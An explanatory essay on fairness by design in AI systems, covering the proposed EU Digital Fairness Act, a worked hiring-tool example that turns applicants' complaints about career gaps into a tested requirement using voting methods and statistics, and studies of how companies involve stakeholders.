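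BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, has called for a legal duty of fairness by design and by default. It also wants companies to bear more of the burden of proof, since customers can't see how a company tests and personalises its interface. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, has discussed a similar duty, more specific rules and better enforcement in reports by the lawyer Christoph Busch and the economist Amelia Fletcher. A general duty could cover tricks that no legislator has thought of yet, but companies can more easily understand what a specific ban forbids.

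On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. The Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states had to write into national law, and re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A new chapter on digital fairness would add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal includes a blacklist of dark patterns, a ban on loot boxes (random paid rewards in games) for minors, and an off switch for addictive features.

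We can't tell from the name of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act whether it contains the general duty that BEUC wants. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) calls the name a misnomer that understates the proposal's scope, which also includes offline commercial practices. For a general duty, an article would have to require companies to consider fairness while they design a product, even if they use none of the listed practices. It would be wrong to cite the proposal as a fairness-by-design law unless someone can point to such an article.

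The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that figure in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) and welcomes parts of the proposal, but argues that it still leaves too much work to users. An off switch, for example, helps only the people who find it and use it. Under fairness by default, an addictive feature would be off until someone turned it on.

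The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on it and may change it. Even if they pass it unchanged, a bank that complies will learn little about whether its lending model treats groups fairly.

### Telling the practice from the label

A company can run a routine bias check on a finished model and call it fairness by design, and the tools don't prevent this. Ciatto and colleagues work out only one path for FairBridge in detail. It leads from a dataset to a list of metrics and then to a correction, which is close to a routine check done earlier. Madaio and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", a public commitment to ethics without concrete action.

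Bias checks are still necessary. In the municipality's case, the provider's tests gave evidence about the scoring models, but they couldn't show that recruiters were unable to change a score, or that people sometimes did the scoring. A company that tests only the model will miss such problems, however good its tests are.

An outsider can find out which of the two a company is doing by asking for five things:

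- a fairness requirement with a date earlier than the first trained model
- a requirement that no metric covers, such as a way to correct wrong data, and the result of testing it
- the name of someone outside the development team who could have stopped the release
- an objection from people the system affects, and the company's answer to it
- a change to the product that the company made because of one of these, with the version before and after

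The last item is the hardest to produce after the fact. A team can fill in a checklist in an afternoon, but it can't easily invent an old application form, the complaint that seasonal workers made about it, and the new form that replaced it. A company may occasionally have no such record for a product because the first design was good. But if fairness has never led it to change any of its products, it is probably using "fairness by design" only as a label.

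## Turning users' judgments into development decisions

A user study changes a product only if someone with authority over it acts on the findings. That usually takes a requirement stating what the system must do, a test of whether the system does it, and a record of who decided what. Suppose a company develops a tool that ranks applicants for office jobs and passes the highest-scoring ones to recruiters. Before redesigning the tool, the company interviews 16 past applicants, and nine mention career gaps. One spent two years caring for her father and thinks the tool rejected her because of that gap.

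### From a complaint to a requirement

The interviews can't show whether she is right, so the developers test the tool on 2,000 real CVs without gaps and a copy of each with a two-year gap. In the copies, they move the earlier jobs back so that the total experience stays the same. The tool shortlists 30% of the originals and 10% of the copies, so she is right that a gap lowers an applicant's chances.

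A requirement such as "The tool must treat people with career gaps fairly" would not help the developers, because one might remove employment dates while another might ask candidates to explain their gaps. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives a similar example from lending, a requirement to treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider some parts of an applicant's finances, and the requirement doesn't specify which.

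*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) argues that fairness requirements should be unambiguous and verifiable. According to *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), many are neither, because knowledge about fairness is scattered across law, ethics and engineering. It also warns that translating a norm into a technical constraint can introduce the translator's interpretation. The company can reduce that risk by showing interviewees the draft requirement, with examples of candidates it would and wouldn't help.

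### Choosing between three rules

The company drafts three rules:

- **A:** The tool ignores all career gaps.
- **B:** The tool ignores gaps except in jobs where the employer shows that recent practice matters, such as payroll work after a change in tax law.
- **C:** The tool counts every gap against the candidate, as it does now.

It then shows 100 past applicants, drawn at random from its records, how each rule would treat the same six candidates, and asks them to rank the rules.

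| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 30 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

The winner depends on how the company counts these rankings:

- **Most first places:** A wins with 45.
- **Instant runoff:** B has the fewest first places and drops out. Its 25 supporters prefer C to A, so C wins by 55 to 45.
- **Borda count:** A first place earns two points and a second place one. B gets 45 + 30 + 50 = 125 points, A gets 90 and C gets 85.
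- **Head to head:** B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 70 to 30.

The same rankings can therefore justify any of the three rules, including the one the tool already follows. The company should choose a method before it sees the results, so that it doesn't pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

A is a weak winner because 55 people rank it last. *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?* (Stairs, 2024) describes the philosopher Eric Pacuit's case for the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. Here, B is the Condorcet winner and also wins the Borda count, but the two methods can disagree. If 60 people ranked the rules A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A, A would beat both rivals head to head, but B would win the Borda count by 140 points to 120. Without C, A would win the Borda count too, so a developer could change the Borda winner by adding an option that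 nobody ranks first.

Head-to-head voting may produce no winner, because A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began the argument over the two methods in the 18th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on job matching, recommends choosing a method to suit the use. It notes that Condorcet methods favour options with majority support, while the Borda count also tends to favour more niche objectives.

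When a company is choosing one rule for all candidates, comparing the options head to head seems better, because the company can easily explain the result to people who wanted a different rule. If there is no head-to-head winner, the company should say so and give its other reasons for the decision.

B's lead over C is clear, but its lead over A could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer B to A runs from about 45% to 65%, so a majority of all past applicants might prefer A.

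### What no vote settles

Of the 100 people, 20 have had a career gap, and 14 of those rank A first. Several explain that under rule B, employers would claim that every job needs recent practice. They may object only to how employers would use B, not to the principle behind it. The company could address this concern by requiring each exception to be approved by a lawyer and stated in the job advertisement. Asking people for their reasons can therefore reduce a disagreement, while voting only measures it. Negotiation can also help, as when the teams in *EARN Fairness* combined their preferred metrics.

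A voting method also can't determine who should vote, or whether some votes should count for more, as they did in *WeBuildAI*. Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, distinguish experts inside an organisation, direct recipients of its decisions, indirect recipients and regulators. In hiring, a placement agency is an indirect recipient. It earns a commission when a candidate gets a job, so it shares candidates' interest in avoiding wrongful rejections, whereas the employer also has to worry about bad hires.

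Nakao and Yokota want systems to produce results that all these groups can accept. Groups with opposing interests may never agree, though, and then someone has to make the decision and take responsibility for it. Because workshops reach few people, Nakao and Yokota also collect preferences through crowdsourcing websites. Crowdsourcing brings in more varied opinions, but many respondents will have nothing at stake in the decision.

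Nor can a majority vote away a minority's legal rights. Suppose 40% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have a career gap. If rule C shortlists 10% of people with gaps and 30% of the others, the results are:

- Women: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%
- Men: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%

Because women's rate is 79% of men's, the employer might have to justify such a rule in court in many countries, even if 90 of the 100 people had voted for it. A candidate whose employment gap resulted from an illness may have further rights under disability law. The company's lawyers should therefore check the rules before anyone ranks them, and remove any that would be illegal.

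Some disagreements are about facts. If people support C because they believe candidates with gaps do worse work, the company should look at evidence of job performance instead of counting how many people believe it.

### Setting a limit and recording the decision

The head of product chooses B and approves this requirement: "For jobs without an approved exception, a career gap of up to five years may lower a candidate's chance of reaching the shortlist by at most two percentage points."

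To help set the limit, the company had asked the same 100 people how many of every 100 candidates with gaps could lose a place on the shortlist before the tool became unfair. Half said two or fewer. Some said none, but a test on a limited number of CVs can't prove that an effect is exactly zero.

Luo and colleagues report in *I think this is fair* that developers commonly require one group's rate of favourable decisions to be at least 80% of another's, or allow a difference of up to ten percentage points. The study's 26 participants tended to set stricter limits. The two conventions can also lead to very different results. If a tool shortlists 5% of men, the 80% rule requires it to shortlist at least 4% of women, while the ten-point limit allows it to shortlist none.

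The developers repeat the CV test on the new model. In 50 of the 2,000 pairs, only the original CV reaches the shortlist, and in 30 only the copy with the gap does. The gap therefore lowers the chance of reaching the shortlist by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.9 points. The whole interval is below the limit, so the model passes.

This test covers only the direct effect of a gap, not the experience that people miss while they are away from work. The company therefore compares the shortlisting rates of actual female and male applicants as well, and files this record:

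| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Interviews, CV tests and rankings, with dates and samples |
| Decision | Rule B, approved by the head of product |
| Rejected options | A, which narrowly lost to B head to head, and C, which lost clearly and carried a legal risk |
| Dissent | 14 of the 20 people with gaps preferred A |
| Test before each release | 2,000 pairs of CVs, with the whole confidence interval below two points |
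| Reasons to reopen | A failed test, or no improvement in how candidates with gaps rate the procedure |

Recording the dissent matters because it tells the company whom to ask after release.

### Checking the result after release

Before the change, rejected candidates with gaps gave the hiring procedure an average of 3.1 out of 7 for fairness, compared with 4.0 among rejected candidates without gaps. Six months after release, the averages are 3.2 and 4.0. The tool meets its requirement, but the people it was supposed to help rate the procedure as only slightly fairer than before. Either they don't know about the new rule, or their gaps still count against them elsewhere in the hiring process.

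The company looks into both possibilities. Only 15% of the respondents have heard of the rule. In the company's records, recruiters also invited 40% of 300 shortlisted candidates without gaps to an interview, but only 28% of 300 with gaps. The difference of 12 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 20 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The redesign seems to have moved part of the problem from the software to the recruiters, who can still see the dates on a CV.

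The candidates might also differ in other ways. To find out, the company hides employment dates for a random half of its vacancies until recruiters have decided whom to invite. If the difference shrinks in that half, the company can hide the dates everywhere. It also explains the rule on the application form. The explanation could raise fairness ratings without getting anyone an interview, so the company needs to track both ratings and interviews.

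### How developers handle fairness requirements

Few teams seem to work this way. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 AI practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. They recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts without mentioning fairness, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average. Participants could fall into more than one category, or none:

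| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| Turning concerns into requirements | 10 started from problems in the data, 3 used formal measures or documents, 2 relied on stakeholders or experts |
| Documenting requirements | 11 used shared platforms, 10 had no official documentation |
| Checking fairness | 3 used fairness metrics, 11 used general performance measures such as accuracy, 12 did little or no evaluation |
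| Weighing fairness against performance, usability and deadlines | 4 treated fairness as a core value, 6 as negotiable, 16 left it out |

The counts are approximate. Another table in the paper gives 2, 16 and 8 for the three ways of checking fairness.

Ten participants said they involved stakeholders or experts in collecting requirements, but they mostly named supervisors, clients and colleagues, and rarely the people the software makes decisions about.

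Participants said they neglected fairness because clients wanted performance and new features, deadlines were tight, and teams had no clear definition of fairness or way to measure it. A data science manager said fairness would lose priority unless it was "explicitly framed as a product requirement". A developer said there had been no trade-off to make because nobody had required fairness. These answers support writing fairness requirements down, though tight deadlines can still override them.

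Most participants in the study worked in teams of four to 12, so the results may not apply to large companies with staff dedicated to responsible AI. Some were unfamiliar with fairness in this sense until the interviewers explained it, and one had said that a model with accuracy above 80% was fair. The study is good evidence that weak practices exist in many settings, but it can't establish how common they are.

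For *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), Boufaied and colleagues also reviewed material published outside academic journals. They recorded 31 passages under a heading that included monitoring, 14 on requirements and policy principles, and nine on testing. They recommend considering fairness from the early stages of development. A team that starts with monitoring may find a problem but have no agreed limit to judge it by.

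### Whom companies consult, and why

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice with commercial practice. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. The documents recommended involving stakeholders in order to share decision-making power, understand a system's social setting, anticipate risks, build public understanding and trust, and allow outside scrutiny.

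Of the practitioners, 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to improve usability, but only 11% wanted to give people affected by the system a say. Legal requirements motivated 28%, who ranked them as their second most important reason on average.

The choice of participants followed the same pattern. End users took part in 58% of the projects. Although 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% involved such people. 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved it. In the hiring example, a company that chose participants this way would consult recruiters and might never hear from candidates about career gaps.

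Kallina and colleagues found no significant link between whether a system affected a group and whether the developers involved that group. That test is weak because 4% of 130 people is only about five. The low percentages are better evidence of neglect.

Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, which happen after a team has usually settled what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees reported working out a system's objective with the people who would use it or be affected by it.

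Eight interviewees said that findings could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said they could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. Nearly half found it hard to get their organisation to act on the findings. One described pressure to "get the answers that we want". That interviewee had also identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the company's reputation.

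Most participants were men based in the UK. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, so Kallina and colleagues reasonably suspect that practitioners less interested in it consult stakeholders even less. They suggest using the law to change companies' incentives, for example by requiring an initial impact assessment that reports how affected communities helped set the system's objective.

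### The case for continuing participation

The recruiters' use of employment dates came to light only because the company kept asking after release. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, want citizens to share decisions throughout a system's life, in five phases:

1. **Co-framing:** defining the problem and the risks
2. **Co-design:** choosing data, types of model and interfaces
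3. **Co-implementation:** reviewing data summaries and error reports while developers build the system
4. **Co-deployment:** testing the system before use and agreeing who is responsible for harm
5. **Co-maintenance:** auditing the system, with a citizens' committee that can recommend changing, suspending or retiring it

The argument for this approach is that each phase involves new decisions, and people who help define the problem can't foresee every later change to the data or model. Those who stay involved also learn how the system works, so they can ask better questions. Mushkani and colleagues propose that communities should have a right of veto at some points, not just an advisory role.

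The proposal came from a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 people: nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates. The participants wanted decision-making power to move closer to affected communities, but no lay citizens took part. Mushkani and colleagues report that community feedback on misclassified cases led to more data collection, but they do not say where this happened. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the lifecycle is practical or reduces harm.

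### The case against it

A continuing panel of 12 candidates who meet for two hours a month, and who each receive $25 an hour plus $40 a month for travel and childcare, costs $1,080 a month, or about $13,000 a year, excluding staff time. The Montréal participants also stressed these costs, and one said monthly meetings would be sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

Making every change wait for the panel can also leave candidates suffering from a known fault for weeks. The company could let developers fix urgent faults immediately and have the panel review the changes afterwards. A veto is harder to accommodate because the company remains legally responsible for a system it can't change without the panel's consent.

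Volunteers may not be representative, and after two years on a panel they may think more like developers than candidates. The company can select members at random from its records, pay them and replace a third each year. It still needs surveys to find out whether other candidates share the panel's views.

These objections are reasons to limit participation to decisions that affect people and are still open. The hiring company needs candidates' views when it considers a new source of data about them or decides what the tool should penalise, but it doesn't need a panel to choose its database software.

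### Consultation that changes nothing

Consulting people without letting them influence decisions is a more serious problem because it uses their time and lets a company claim their support. This can happen even when participants contribute a lot. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes projects in which users helped identify problems and design interfaces, while researchers usually chose the models, training procedures and objectives. In an education project, by contrast, students' annotations directly shaped how the model was specialised. Candidates who could comment only on the hiring tool's interface would have had no way to stop it from penalising career gaps.

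*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) uses four levels of participation: consult, include, collaborate and own. At the "include" level, participants can change options the researchers created, and at the "own" level they have authority over the outcome. The labels describe what participants are allowed to do, so a reader still has to find out what happened in a given study.

A simple test is to ask which decision the study could have changed, and whether it did. Before the study starts, the team should write down the decision, the available options, who will decide and when, and what result would lead to a different choice. Afterwards, it should add what it decided and why. Here is how the test applies to the hiring company, along with an opinion survey that it might also have run:

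| Study | Decision it could have changed | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Whether to investigate career gaps | Yes, the company tested the tool |
| Rankings | Which of three rules to adopt | Yes, B replaced C |
| Survey after release | Whether the new rule was enough | Yes, the company examined what recruiters were doing |
| Opinion survey after the company has signed a three-year contract for the tool | None | No |

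Even a genuine consultation can end in a "no" in the last column. The participants may have supported the existing plan, or the company may have had a good reason to reject their view, such as a legal duty. The team's notes from before the study help distinguish these cases from those in which the decision was never open to change.

A company's record over many studies can suggest whether users' judgments affect its decisions. Suppose a company has run ten independent studies, each with a 30% chance of favouring a change of plan. The chance that none favours a change is about 3% (0.7¹⁰), so if the company has never changed a plan, it is probably ignoring the results or running studies only after it has decided.
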